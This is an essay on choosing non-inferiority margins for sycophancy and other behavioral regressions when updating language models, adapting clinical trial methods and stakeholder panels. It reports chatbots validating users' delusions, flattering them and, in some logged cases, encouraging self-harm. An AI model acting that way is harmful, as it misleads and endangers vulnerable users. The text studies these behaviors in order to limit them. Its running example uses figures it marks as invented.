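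*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. A separate model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, most often because Claude had validated something the user already believed. Another 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The last two figures are probably too low, because many users never return to report what happened.

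A rough calculation shows how much depends on the definition of harm. Suppose 4% of those conversations contained a sycophantic reply, and those replies caused all the distorted beliefs. The probability of a distorted belief per sycophantic reply would be

0.048% / 4% = 1.2%, or about one in 83.

This probability is 1,200 times the invented probability of a serious harm. A half-point regression would add 6,000 distorted beliefs per 100 million conversations. A developer who tolerated only 5 would need a margin of about 0.0004 points, which is too small to test. A developer must therefore either tolerate thousands of extra distorted beliefs or count only those with serious consequences.

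Evidence on serious harm consists mostly of case reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. Many of the harms began in the spring and summer of 2025, around the time of OpenAI's sycophantic update, although chatbot use was also growing. The accounts came from people who wanted to report harm, and Morrin and colleagues say the accounts don't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

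Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of Danish psychiatric records that found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. Futurism reports that the records covered about 54,000 patients, so the observed rate is roughly one in 1,400. The true rate could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots, or lower, if some of these patients would have got worse anyway. The observed rate can't be converted into a probability of harm per reply, because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot or how many sycophantic replies they received.

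### What false answers do to people

Most of the evidence on false answers concerns medicine, and it measures potential harm rather than injuries. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

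More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A developer who set a margin only for hallucinations would miss most of these errors. A candidate model could even lower its hallucination rate by giving shorter answers that leave out more essential advice.

Potential harm becomes actual harm only if someone acts on the answer and nobody corrects it in time. A poll by the health research group KFF, which Medical Brief reports, found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. For mental health the share was 42%. A developer can estimate the harm probability by multiplying the steps together. Suppose half of users follow a false medical answer, 42% of those don't see a doctor, and one in 100 of the remaining cases ends in injury. Then

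0.5 × 0.42 × 0.01 = 0.0021, or about one in 480.

The 42% comes from the poll on physical health, and the other two figures are invented. The poll covers everyone who asked about physical health, but people who received a false, comforting answer may be less likely than the rest to see a doctor. The result isn't reliable, but it shows which step a developer should study first.

### Margins when the harm probability is uncertain

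One objection is that a developer who doesn't know the harm probability within a factor of 100 can justify almost any margin. The developer could use a range of probabilities, but it's easy to make the mistake of averaging the margins. Suppose harm probabilities of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 all seem equally likely. The corresponding margins are 5, 0.5 and 0.05 points. Their average is 1.85 points, which would let the candidate pass.

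That average is misleading, because expected harm is proportional to the probability, not to the margin. The average probability is 0.000037, which gives

margin = 5 / (100,000,000 × 0.000037) = 0.00135, or 0.135 points,

and the candidate fails. A small chance that sycophancy is very dangerous therefore matters much more than an equal chance that it is almost harmless.

Another answer is to calculate the probability of harm at which the verdict would change. With a tolerance of 5 harms a week, the candidate passes only if fewer than about one sycophantic reply in 157,000 causes a serious harm. Experts may agree on whether the probability is above or below that threshold even if they can't agree on its exact value.

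A margin of exactly 0.5 points arguably implies more precision than the guesses behind it support. But the harm is uncertain whichever anchor a developer uses. A developer who adopts a margin of 1 point for any reason accepts up to a million extra sycophantic replies a week at this scale, whatever their effects. Calculating the harm may prompt someone to reduce that uncertainty.

### Test prompts, real use and vulnerable users

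The formula treats half a point on the test as half a point in real conversations, where the prompts are usually easier. But a change on the test can differ in size from the change in real traffic, even when both are in the same direction. After OpenAI's October 2025 update, the share of replies about mental health that fell short on its hard test dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the test and about 80% in real traffic. For self-harm, they were 61% and 65%.

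A developer who knows how the two rates are related can adjust for this. If a regression of 1 point on the test usually means 0.1 points in real use, the margin on the test should be ten times the margin for real use. To learn how the rates are related, the developer has to measure the behavior in a sample of real conversations. Sharma and colleagues did this by having models classify and summarize users' chats, without reading the chats themselves.

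An average can also hide a large regression among the people most at risk. About one conversation in 300 in the Claude study showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Suppose all the serious harm in the running example falls on such users, who account for 0.3% of conversations. The harm probability for them would then be about one in 300 per sycophantic reply. If a candidate flattered them 5 points more often and treated everyone else as before, the overall rate would rise by only

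5 × 0.003 = 0.015 points.

But it would cause

300,000 conversations × 0.05 × 1/300 = 50

extra harms a week, ten times the limit. The standard test would almost certainly miss this, since only about 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would come from vulnerable users.

This group needs a separate test, with its own margin of 0.5 points and at least several thousand prompts. The FDA took a similar precaution when it asked companies to include older and sicker patients in diabetes trials. The test should show how the model responds to people in crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from users who had been through delusional spirals and found that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts.

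Harm may also build up over many conversations. In the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied that gave a duration, people had typically used a chatbot for about a year. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. If the hundredth flattering reply does more damage than the first, a single probability of harm per reply will be wrong for nearly every user. A developer could instead test long simulated conversations and set a margin for the share that end badly.

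### Separate margins by severity

Developers can give each level of severity its own margin, since it makes little sense to count missed apologies and suicides in the same total. Medicine already has suitable severity scales. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded mistaken medical recommendations using World Health Organization categories that range from no harm to death. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers used the more severe grade.

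Here is the running example with three levels of harm. Every input is invented:

| Harm | Probability per sycophantic reply | Tolerated extra harms | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as a needless quarrel | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a week | 1 point | Pass |
| Serious, such as a hospital admission | 1 in 100,000 | 5 a week | 0.5 points | Fail |
| Death | 1 in 10 million | 1 a year | 0.19 points | Fail |

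All three margins apply to the same sycophancy rate, so a candidate has to meet the smallest one. This could block a candidate that only gives more compliments, even though compliments probably never cause deaths. A developer can solve this by grading each reply by severity. Sharma and colleagues rated failing to correct a mistaken statistic as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. The developer could then allow a fairly large rise in mild sycophancy and almost none in replies that confirm delusions. However, severe replies are rare. At the rate in the Claude study, only about eight of 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain one, so the developer would again need specially chosen prompts and an estimate of how they relate to real use.

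### Whether any added serious harm is tolerable

Some people will reject the calculation because it lets a company plan for a certain number of injuries. If the tolerated number is zero, the margin is also zero, and in practice every update would have to reduce the behavior. That may be reasonable for replies that encourage suicide, which developers can still reduce and few users would miss.

A zero margin is harder to defend as a rule for all serious harm, because blocking every update with any added risk would sometimes leave users worse off. Keeping the incumbent also harms people, 40 a week in the running example, and a candidate that flatters slightly more might prevent other harms by giving better medical advice. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing was more likely to allow severe harm than even the worst system they tested.

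However, the people hurt by extra flattery may not be the ones who benefit from better medical advice, and they never agreed to the exchange. Subtracting one group's gains from the other's losses treats them as a single person. A developer could instead limit each kind of harm separately, but this would block some updates that would save more people than they hurt. Evidence about harm probabilities can show how much benefit would be lost, but whether to accept that loss, and whether 5 is the right number to tolerate, depends on whose judgment counts.

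## Margins from the judgment of stakeholders

Every method so far requires the developer to choose a number that can't be measured, such as the fraction of an improvement to preserve, the multiplier for the noise, or the number of extra hospital admissions to tolerate each week. Stakeholders are the people a release affects and those who answer for it. The case for relying on them is that if every margin contains a value judgment, the people entitled to make that judgment should make it openly instead of leaving it to the engineer who sets the margin.

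The argument for relying on stakeholders' judgment is most persuasive when one group gains from an update and another bears the risk. If a candidate model writes better code but flatters users more, the developer earns money while users and their families bear the harm. A developer who sets the margin alone decides how much risk other people should take for the developer's gain. A panel of stakeholders can also name a margin when there is no unmitigated model to compare with and no reliable estimate of harm.

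Medical researchers accept this principle more often than they follow it. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends that a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers set the margin in advance, by asking how many more patients in every 100 could get worse. Attard, Totton and colleagues (2022), in *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, surveyed 41 people who had worked on non-inferiority trials. Thirty-three said they had based the margin on what a relevant group would consider important, but only 24 had sought anyone's opinion, and only four of those had consulted patients. Trials typically consulted about 14 people, and half of the trials recruited whoever was convenient. Nine respondents had no confidence at all that their margin reflected patients' views, while none said this about clinicians' views.

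Investigators often publish little justification for their margins. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* (Althunian, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) examined 68 drug trials that had not used the standard historical methods and found that 42 relied on expert opinion. *Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) found justifications as short as "deemed appropriate". In *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* (2025), margins in 67 trials that counted deaths ranged from 0.4% to 19%. Differences between diseases must explain some of that range, but readers can't tell how much if investigators don't explain their choices.

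### What DELTA2 recommends

The most detailed advice on choosing such numbers concerns the target difference, the benefit an ordinary trial aims to detect. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, describe seven ways to choose it. To find out what difference is important, they favor asking for opinions or using patients' or doctors' ratings as an anchor. They advise against the distribution method, which derives the difference from the measurement's imprecision, much as a noise margin does. They also advise against picking a target only because it allows the smallest trial.

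The guidance's central rule is that at least one key group, such as patients, doctors, regulators or funders, should consider the target difference important. Applied to margins, this rule would mean that a margin has to satisfy the most demanding group rather than the average one, which the guidance summary doesn't discuss. For example, if a loss of half a point matters to patients, a margin of 1 point would be too wide, even if doctors and funders would not mind the loss.

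### Anonymous rounds

A panel that meets in a room may end up with the margin of its most senior or most talkative member. The Delphi method avoids this by collecting opinions in writing:

1. The organizers choose the members, write a briefing and decide what will count as agreement.
2. Each member privately names a margin and explains it.
3. The organizers send everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names.
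4. The members answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or the panel reaches a limit fixed at the start.

Cook and colleagues used two rounds to develop DELTA2, one before and one after a two-day workshop. Only one of the 24 opinion-seeking trials in the survey by Attard and colleagues set its margin this way.

In the running example, a member who first names a margin of 2 points might read another member's note that this allows 2 million more sycophantic replies a week, and lower it to 1. The method is meant to produce changes like this, but members can also see the middle of the group's answers, and some will move toward it just to agree. Publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones lets outsiders see how much the members moved, and the written reasons may show why.

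### Asking how much loss people would accept

A survey can reach more people than a panel. In the simplest kind, respondents are told the benefit of a new treatment and asked for the largest loss they would find acceptable in return. In *The choice of the noninferiority margin in clinical trials*, Gayet-Ageron, Agoritsas and colleagues (2015) put such a question to researchers who had published trials, randomly varying the details of two hypothetical studies. The margins respondents chose depended on the patients' initial risk, the type of outcome and the benefits of the new treatment.

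Open questions like this are hard to answer, and any figure in the question can pull the answers toward it. A "take it or leave it" survey instead shows each person one loss and asks for a yes or no. By showing different losses to different people, researchers can see where acceptance falls off. Pong, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, did this with 106 doctors and other clinicians. Each read a summary of an invented trial in which critically ill children with blood infections received antibiotics for either 7 or 14 days. More children died after the shorter treatment in every version, but the result was always within the stated margin. These are the shares who would accept the shorter treatment:

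| Margin for deaths | Clinicians who accepted |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 79% |
| 20 points | 44% |

With only 33 or 34 people in each of the first two groups, the gap between 73% and 79% could easily be chance. The drop in acceptance at 20 points is probably real. Even after a survey, someone has to decide what share of clinicians must accept a loss before it can serve as the margin. If at least half must accept it, the largest allowable loss is somewhere between 10 and 20 points. If the threshold is 90%, none of the three losses qualifies.

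Members of the public seem more cautious. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023), in *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, asked 401 Americans about trials of new drugs for infections. Just over half would not join a trial that allowed the new drug to be 10% less effective than existing ones. Those who would join wanted clear benefits in return and a recommendation from their doctor. On average, respondents rated the importance of knowing the margin at 7.8 out of 10. The survey suggests that a margin doctors find ordinary can put off many of the people it affects. It does not establish that patients are stricter than doctors, because joining a trial is a different decision from accepting its results, and the clinicians were judging deaths.

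Investigators can use surveys to tighten a margin as well as to justify one. Sidi, Stockton and Harel (2024) cite a trial in early Hodgkin lymphoma whose investigators surveyed clinical experts and then adopted a stricter margin than they had planned (*Non-inferiority Clinical Trials*).

### Discrete choice experiments

People asked to rate the importance of honesty and of useful answers can give both the highest rating, but a discrete choice experiment forces them to trade one for the other. Participants repeatedly choose between two or more imaginary options that differ in several features, and researchers infer the importance of each feature from the choices. *Patient preferences for conservative treatment of shoulder pain*, for example, describes treatments by their success rate (50%, 70% or 90%) and other characteristics.

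For a language model, the options could be versions with different coding scores and sycophancy rates. Suppose the choices fit this formula, in which both measures are in percentage points and the weights are invented:

value = 0.06 × coding score − 0.6 × sycophancy rate.

In a standard model of such choices, the chance that someone picks the candidate over the incumbent is

1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d is the candidate's value minus the incumbent's. If the two values are equal, the chance is 50%. Dividing the weights gives the rate of exchange, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution:

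0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1.

Each extra point on the coding test therefore makes up for 0.1 points of sycophancy. In the running example, the upper bound on the regression is 0.785 points, so the candidate would pass only if its coding score improved by at least about 7.9 points. An improvement of 10 points would be enough, since it justifies a margin of 1 point, but an improvement of 5 points would justify a margin of only 0.5. The coding gain is uncertain too, so a careful developer would use the low end of its interval.

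The method shows which benefit offsets the regression, but the exchange rate is an average. *Patient Priorities Concerning Treatment Decisions for Advanced Neuroendocrine Tumors*, a study of cancer patients, found that some cared most about controlling the tumor, while others put something else first. A programmer and someone who uses a chatbot for companionship may likewise want different exchange rates, and the second person gains nothing from better code.

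### Margins for doctors' working hours

Work schedules have no past placebo trials on which to base a margin. In 2011 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets the rules for training doctors in the US, limited first-year trainees to 16 hours on duty at a time. Critics argued that the limit forced trainees to hand over patients at bad moments and miss valuable experience. The FIRST trial tested whether more flexible hours would harm surgical patients. Its investigators randomly assigned 117 training programs to two groups, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *Well Rested Versus Well Trained Doctors* (2017). One group kept the existing rules, and the other could schedule shifts of any length.

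The investigators set the margin at 1.25 percentage points for deaths and serious complications within 30 days of surgery, or one extra patient in 80. They had no historical effect to take a fraction of, so they had to judge how much extra harm better continuity and training could justify. In the results, published in 2016, the rates were 9.1% with flexible hours and 9.0% with standard hours. The upper end of the confidence interval was equivalent to an increase of about half a point, so flexible hours would have met a margin half as large.

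The main criticism was that others had made the decision for the people it affected. Public Citizen's *Letter to OHRP Regarding the FIRST Trial* (2015), a complaint to federal officials, accused the trial of "egregious ethical and regulatory violations". It objected that the trial had assigned trainees at about 160 hospitals to schedules that could include shifts of unlimited length. According to Relias Media's *No patient harm with longer duty hours according to FIRST trial results*, the ethics board at Northwestern University, which led the trial, had decided that the trial was not human subjects research and waived informed consent. The ACGME replied that ethics boards had reviewed the trial and that it did not consider the trial unethical.

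Trainees were divided. Medical students joined the complaint, but the American College of Surgeons' association for trainees welcomed the results and called flexible hours "essential" to surgical training, according to HealthLeaders. The ACGME helped to fund the trial, exempted the participating programs from its rules, and later proposed raising the limit for first-year trainees to 28 hours. None of this makes 1.25 points the wrong margin, but patients bore the risk, and the margin would have been easier to defend to them if a panel that included patients had agreed on it.

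The size of the margin mattered more in iCOMPARE, a similar trial in internal medicine with a margin of 1 percentage point for deaths. soon.works' *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?* reports that death rates improved by 0.4 points less under flexible hours, with an upper bound of 0.93. Flexible hours passed, but they would have failed with a margin of 0.9, so if a patient on the panel had argued for a slightly smaller margin, that could have reversed the main verdict. Flexible hours did fail the trial's tests for readmissions within 30 days and for long hospital stays.

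### Margins as product decisions

Companies that test changes to websites and apps routinely set margins, usually without outside advice. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* describes the practice for guardrail metrics, measures that a change should not make noticeably worse, such as loading time or crashes. In its example, a team allows pages to load up to 50 milliseconds more slowly. Spotify says the size of the margin is a product decision rather than a statistical one, because it depends on how much delay the team would accept in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

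Spotify advises teams to start with a test that only detects clear harm, similar to the no-detected-harm rule. It advises moving to non-inferiority tests once teams have followed a metric through at least a dozen experiments and can say what regression they would tolerate. A margin chosen too early may be so loose that harmful changes pass, or so tight that it blocks most changes and frustrated teams want to remove the guardrail. A panel could set a margin with the same problems if none of its members know how much a behavior rate normally varies.

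Letting the product team set the margin makes sense for loading times, because users notice slow pages and can complain or leave. Sycophancy is different, since many users prefer it and the people it hurts may not be users. The team also benefits from the gain that the margin allows, so it has a reason to set a wide one.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules in response. Such surveys can identify replies that people consider wrong, but they don't establish what rate of those replies is acceptable. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked users or the public for a tolerance margin.

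### Three panel members and one update

Suppose a panel of three considers the running example, and its members name margins of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. The candidate's upper bound is 0.785 points, so the verdict depends on how the developer combines the answers:

| Rule | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest member | 0.5 points | Fail |
| Median | 1 point | Pass |
| Average | 1.17 points | Pass |
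| Most lenient member | 2 points | Pass |

With an odd number of members, the median gives the same verdict as a majority vote in which each member applies their own margin. It is also less sensitive than the average to one member's exaggeration. If the most lenient member said 20 points instead of 2, the average would rise to 7.2 points, but the median would stay at 1.

Its weakness is that it can ignore the member with the best reason to object. If the person who named 0.5 points treats patients with delusions, outvoting them two to one does not answer their concern. Using the strictest margin protects that person but gives everyone a veto, and some members may want no regression at all. *Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020), a draft report for the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, sets out a similar argument that any loss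 of effectiveness affects patients, so an assessment of value for money should arguably allow none. Under a strictest-member rule, one person with that view could block every candidate that wasn't demonstrably better than the incumbent. A separate test for vulnerable users, with a margin set by people who know them, seems a better way to protect a minority than a veto over the general margin.

Sidi, Stockton and Harel propose another approach, which treats disagreement as uncertainty about the margin. They regard the experts as a sample from a larger group and add the uncertainty in their average answer to the uncertainty in the trial. The standard deviation of the three answers here is 0.76 points. Adapted to this case, their test subtracts the average margin from the estimated regression and adds 1.645 combined standard errors:

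0.5 − 1.17 + 1.645 × √(0.173² + 0.76² / 3) = 0.11 points.

The candidate fails because the result is not below zero, although it would pass if the developer treated the average as exact. A panel of five with the same average and spread would be large enough for it to pass, though the formula is only approximate with so few people. The penalty keeps shrinking as the panel grows, even if a third of the members still consider 0.5 points the limit. The method therefore protects against consulting too few people, but it does not prevent the developer from overruling a minority.

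The choice of experts can greatly affect whether a trial passes. Sidi and colleagues simulated trials of a drug that worked exactly as well as the standard one, with 250 patients in each group and some missing results. When they used the opinions of 300 doctors, 49% of the trials passed. Using only the most lenient of the 300 raised this to 93%, and using only the strictest lowered it to 5%. They call the experts' average opinion the "objective" margin, but averaging only makes the result less dependent on any one person.

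### Interests, framing and small numbers

A developer who appoints the panel can influence the margin without changing the data. If the members who named 1 and 2 points both work for the developer, replacing either of them with an outsider who names 0.5 would lower the median to 0.5, and the candidate would fail. Publishing each member's margin and affiliations would reveal this influence but wouldn't change the result. Changing it would require a majority of independent members, preferably appointed by someone other than the developer. Employees can still contribute, since they know the consequences of blocking a release.

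Wording can also influence the answers. The same regression can be described as a rise in the sycophancy rate from 4.0% to 4.5%, a drop in the share of acceptable replies from 96% to 95.5%, or an extra half a million sycophantic replies a week if users have 100 million relevant conversations in that time. All three are correct, but the last sounds much worse than the second. To check for this effect, the organizers could randomly split the respondents to a large survey in half and give each half a different description. If one half typically names a margin of 0.5 points and the other 2 points, the answers reflect the wording more than people's values.

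People may also be poor judges of small rates, whatever the wording, and the survey by Pong and colleagues gives some reason to think this applies even to professionals. Some versions of its invented trial combined a death rate of 5% after the longer treatment with a margin of 20 points, which would allow five times as many deaths. Yet the initial death rate made no significant difference to whether clinicians accepted the result. They may have considered only the added deaths, or not thought much about the margin.

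Counts make the question more concrete. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, suggest that clinicians picture 100 patients and ask how much worse the results could be. The rates in the running example are low, so 1,000 conversations work better, with 40 sycophantic replies from the incumbent and 45 from the candidate. The panel should also see the weekly total, because the same increase can sound trivial as five in 1,000 and alarming as half a million a week.

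A panel could also decide how many extra serious harms a week are tolerable instead of judging rates, and analysts could convert that number into a margin with the harm formula. With the invented figures from the previous section, raising the tolerated number from 5 to 10 would raise the margin from 0.5 points to 1 point, and the candidate would pass.

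## Absolute or relative margins

A panel that allows five extra sycophantic replies per 1,000 conversations has set an absolute margin, a limit in percentage points. If it had allowed "an eighth more than now", it would have set a relative margin, a proportion of the incumbent's rate. In the running example both come to half a point, but only because the incumbent's rate is 4.0%. Any of the anchors can be expressed either way (the FDA's limits on heart risk were ratios, for instance), and the two kinds of margin can permit very different things:

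| Incumbent's rate | Highest rate under a 1-point margin | Highest rate under a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 4% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% |

The two margins are equal only at an incumbent rate of 5%. At 0.1%, the absolute margin allows the behavior to become eleven times as common, while the relative margin allows an increase of 0.02 percentage points.

### What each scale protects

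An absolute margin tracks the number of people affected. With 100 million relevant conversations a week, a regression of 1 point adds a million bad replies, whether the incumbent's rate was 0.1% or 50%. A relative margin of 20% would allow 20,000 extra bad replies in the first case and 10 million in the second. If each reply does the same damage, it's hard to see why users should accept 500 times as much extra damage from a behavior because it was already common. The harm formula gives a margin in points for this reason. A relative margin also favors developers whose incumbents behave badly, since a 20% margin allows a regression of 2.4 points from an incumbent at 12% but only 0.8 points from one at 4%.

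The main argument for relative margins is that they keep their meaning when base rates differ. The FDA illustrates this with four hypothetical studies of a drug that always prevents a quarter of treatment failures. The difference between drug and placebo ranges from 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the placebo failure rate. Behavior rates may work similarly. If a behavior appears on 4% of deliberately difficult test prompts and 0.4% of ordinary ones, a rise of 0.5 percentage points on the test could correspond to a rise of only 0.05 points in real use, although the relative increase is 12.5% in both cases.

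Proportional changes on a test don't always carry over to real traffic. After OpenAI's October 2025 update, the percentage reductions on the test and in real traffic were similar for self-harm but quite different for other mental health conversations. A developer who uses a relative margin because they expect proportions to carry over should still check it against real conversations.

Relative margins also catch a doubling of a rare behavior. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a rise from 5% to 10% and one from 45% to 50% both harm 50 more patients per 1,000, yet many investigators would consider the first more important. A defender of absolute margins can answer that rare behaviors seem more alarming because they are often more severe, which calls for a smaller absolute margin rather than a relative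 one.

That answer works if the developer can estimate the harm. Without an estimate, a relative margin at least prevents a rare behavior from multiplying unnoticed, and a sudden doubling may be a sign that something went wrong in training.

### The running example under a 20% margin

A 20% margin on the incumbent's 4.0% rate is 0.8 points, and the upper bound on the candidate's increase is 0.785 points, so the candidate seems to pass. But the 4.0% is an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. If the incumbent's true rate is 3.8%, a 20% margin is 0.76 points. A developer who declared a margin of 0.8 points in advance can accept the pass. If the declared margin was 20%, the developer has to test whether the candidate's rate is less than 1.2 times the incumbent's, allowing for uncertainty in both rates.

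To do this, the developer subtracts 1.2 times the incumbent's rate from the candidate's rate:

0.045 − 1.2 × 0.040 = −0.003, or −0.30 points.

A negative result favors the candidate. To find its standard error, give each prompt a score calculated the same way, counting 1 for each version that shows the behavior and 0 for each that doesn't:

| Which version shows the behavior | Prompts | Score | Score squared |
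|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 275 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Candidate only | 175 | 1 | 1 |
| Incumbent only | 125 | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| Neither | 9,425 | 0 | 0 |

The average square is

(275 × 0.04 + 175 × 1 + 125 × 1.44) / 10,000 = 0.0366.

Subtracting the square of the average score gives a variance of

0.0366 − 0.003² = 0.036591,

and the standard error is

√(0.036591 / 10,000) = 0.00191, or 0.191 points.

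The upper bound is therefore

−0.30 + 1.645 × 0.191 = +0.015 points.

The candidate narrowly fails because the value is not below zero. The candidate would pass with a relative margin of 20.4%, or if the same proportions had come from slightly more than 11,000 prompts.

The standard error is larger than the earlier 0.173 points because an error in the incumbent's measured rate affects both the regression and the margin. If the incumbent misbehaves more than usual during the test, the regression looks smaller and the margin looks larger, both of which favor the candidate. Treating the 0.8-point margin as fixed ignores this. With rates like these, a candidate whose true rate was exactly 1.2 times the incumbent's would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

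The same conflict can arise in drug trials. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, imagine a trial with 400 patients in each group, in which the standard treatment fails for 20 patients and the new one for 24. The investigators expected a failure rate of 5% and would tolerate up to 10%. If they read that limit as an increase of 5 points, the new treatment passes, with a p-value of 0.007 against a threshold of 0.025. If they read it as a doubling, the p-value is 0.041 and the new treatment does not pass. The data are compatible with true failure rates of 3% and 7%, which differ by less than 5 points but by more than a factor of two.

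White and colleagues recommend stating the margin's scale in the protocol. To choose it, they suggest imagining a slightly different base rate. If only 3% of patients failed on the standard treatment, would the limit for the new one be 8% (the same absolute margin) or 6% (the same relative margin)? A developer could ask a panel the same kind of question about an incumbent model whose rate was 2% instead of 4%.

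### The price of testing rare behaviors

Relative margins become very expensive as behaviors become rare. Suppose the incumbent's rate is 0.1% and the two versions differ on 0.1% of prompts. For a candidate with no true regression to pass 80% of the time with a margin of 0.02 points, the sample-size formula gives

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.001 / 0.0002² ≈ 155,000 prompts.

Even this number of prompts is too small for a 20% margin, because it was calculated with the 0.02 points fixed. Allowing for uncertainty in the incumbent's rate raises it to about 192,000 prompts. With 10,000 prompts, each version would show the behavior about ten times. If both showed it exactly ten times, including five times on the same prompts, the developer couldn't rule out an 80% increase.

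At this rate, an absolute margin of 1 point requires so few prompts that the formula becomes unreliable. It gives 62 prompts, and most likely neither version would misbehave on any of them. If the candidate never shows the behavior, the developer needs about 270 prompts to rule out a true rate of 1.1%. That is a small number of prompts, but the result shows only that the behavior has probably not become eleven times as common.

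Testing a relative margin takes fewer prompts if they are chosen to provoke the behavior. If they raise the incumbent's rate to 4%, and the discordance rate is 3%, testing a 20% margin takes about 3,600 prompts. However, the developer must then assume that a 20% increase on provocative prompts means roughly a 20% increase on ordinary ones.

Medical investigators also consider sample size when choosing between absolute and relative margins. In the trial that White and colleagues describe, a margin of 5 points requires 800 patients, while ruling out a doubling requires 1,664. They consider it reasonable to choose the scale that needs fewer patients if clinical considerations don't decide the choice. For a language model, the practical consequences of a regression often will decide it, since a developer who uses points to reduce grading may miss a tenfold increase in a dangerous behavior.

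### Counting good replies or bad ones

A relative margin also depends on which outcome the developer counts. Suppose the developer in the running example counts acceptable replies, which are 96% of the incumbent's replies, and allows a 20% relative loss. The candidate's share of acceptable replies could then be as low as 76.8%, so its sycophancy rate could be as high as 23.2%, compared with the incumbent's 4%.

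Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, found a real trial in which this choice changed a verdict. The INES trial compared two forms of in vitro fertilization (IVF) with a simpler fertility treatment, insemination. The investigators expected 40% of couples on the simpler treatment to achieve a single pregnancy within a year, and they would accept 27.5% with IVF. The same limit gives four possible margins, and these were the results for one form of IVF:

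| Scale | Margin | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | −12.5 points | −4 points | −14 to 6 | Fail |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.13 | Pass |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.90 to 1.29 | Fail |
| Odds ratio | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.57 to 1.26 | Pass |

The investigators had planned the trial using the difference but reported a ratio of success rates and concluded that this form of IVF was non-inferior. The trial would have needed 133 couples per group if planned with the ratio of success rates, 190 with the difference and 235 with the ratio of failure rates.

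For unwanted behavior in language models, the relative margin should apply to the rate of bad replies. The recovery percentages that people cite for compressed models are based on successes. A model that recovers 99% of a 99.9% rate of acceptable replies has a bad-reply rate of about 1.1%, up from 0.1%. When the unwanted behavior is rare, a relative margin on good replies is nearly the same as an absolute one, because the rate of good replies is close to 100%.

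### When the base rate is far from what was planned

Much of the clinical dispute concerns trials in which investigators chose a margin expecting one event rate and then observed a very different one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that investigators had overestimated the event rate under standard care for 31 of 55 outcomes. With an absolute margin, an overestimate makes the test more lenient in relative terms. In the ISAR-SAFE trial, event rates were so low that the new treatment met its absolute margin even though the data were compatible with a threefold increase in risk. According to Quartagno and colleagues, the investigators declined to conclude that the treatment was non-inferior.

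*Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* (Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this matters in 48 comparisons with absolute margins. It converted each margin into a ratio using the event rate the investigators had expected, then applied that ratio to the observed rate. The verdict changed in 11 comparisons. In ten of those, a treatment that had passed now failed, and none of the ten conclusions had warned readers about the problem.

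CLASP IID, which compared two devices for repairing leaking heart valves, set a margin of 15 points based on an expected harmful event rate of 25% in the control group. The actual rate was only 4.8%, so the margin would have let the new device quadruple it. Recalculated for the actual rate, the margin was 2.9 points. The upper bound on the difference in rates was 5.1 points, so the new device passed under the original margin but would have failed under the recalculated one. The reverse happened in OPTIMIZE, a trial of two stents. Its control rate was 9.5% instead of the expected 6.5%, which widened the recalculated margin from 3.6 to 5.2 points. The upper bound was 3.8 points, so the new stent failed under the original margin but would have passed under the wider one.

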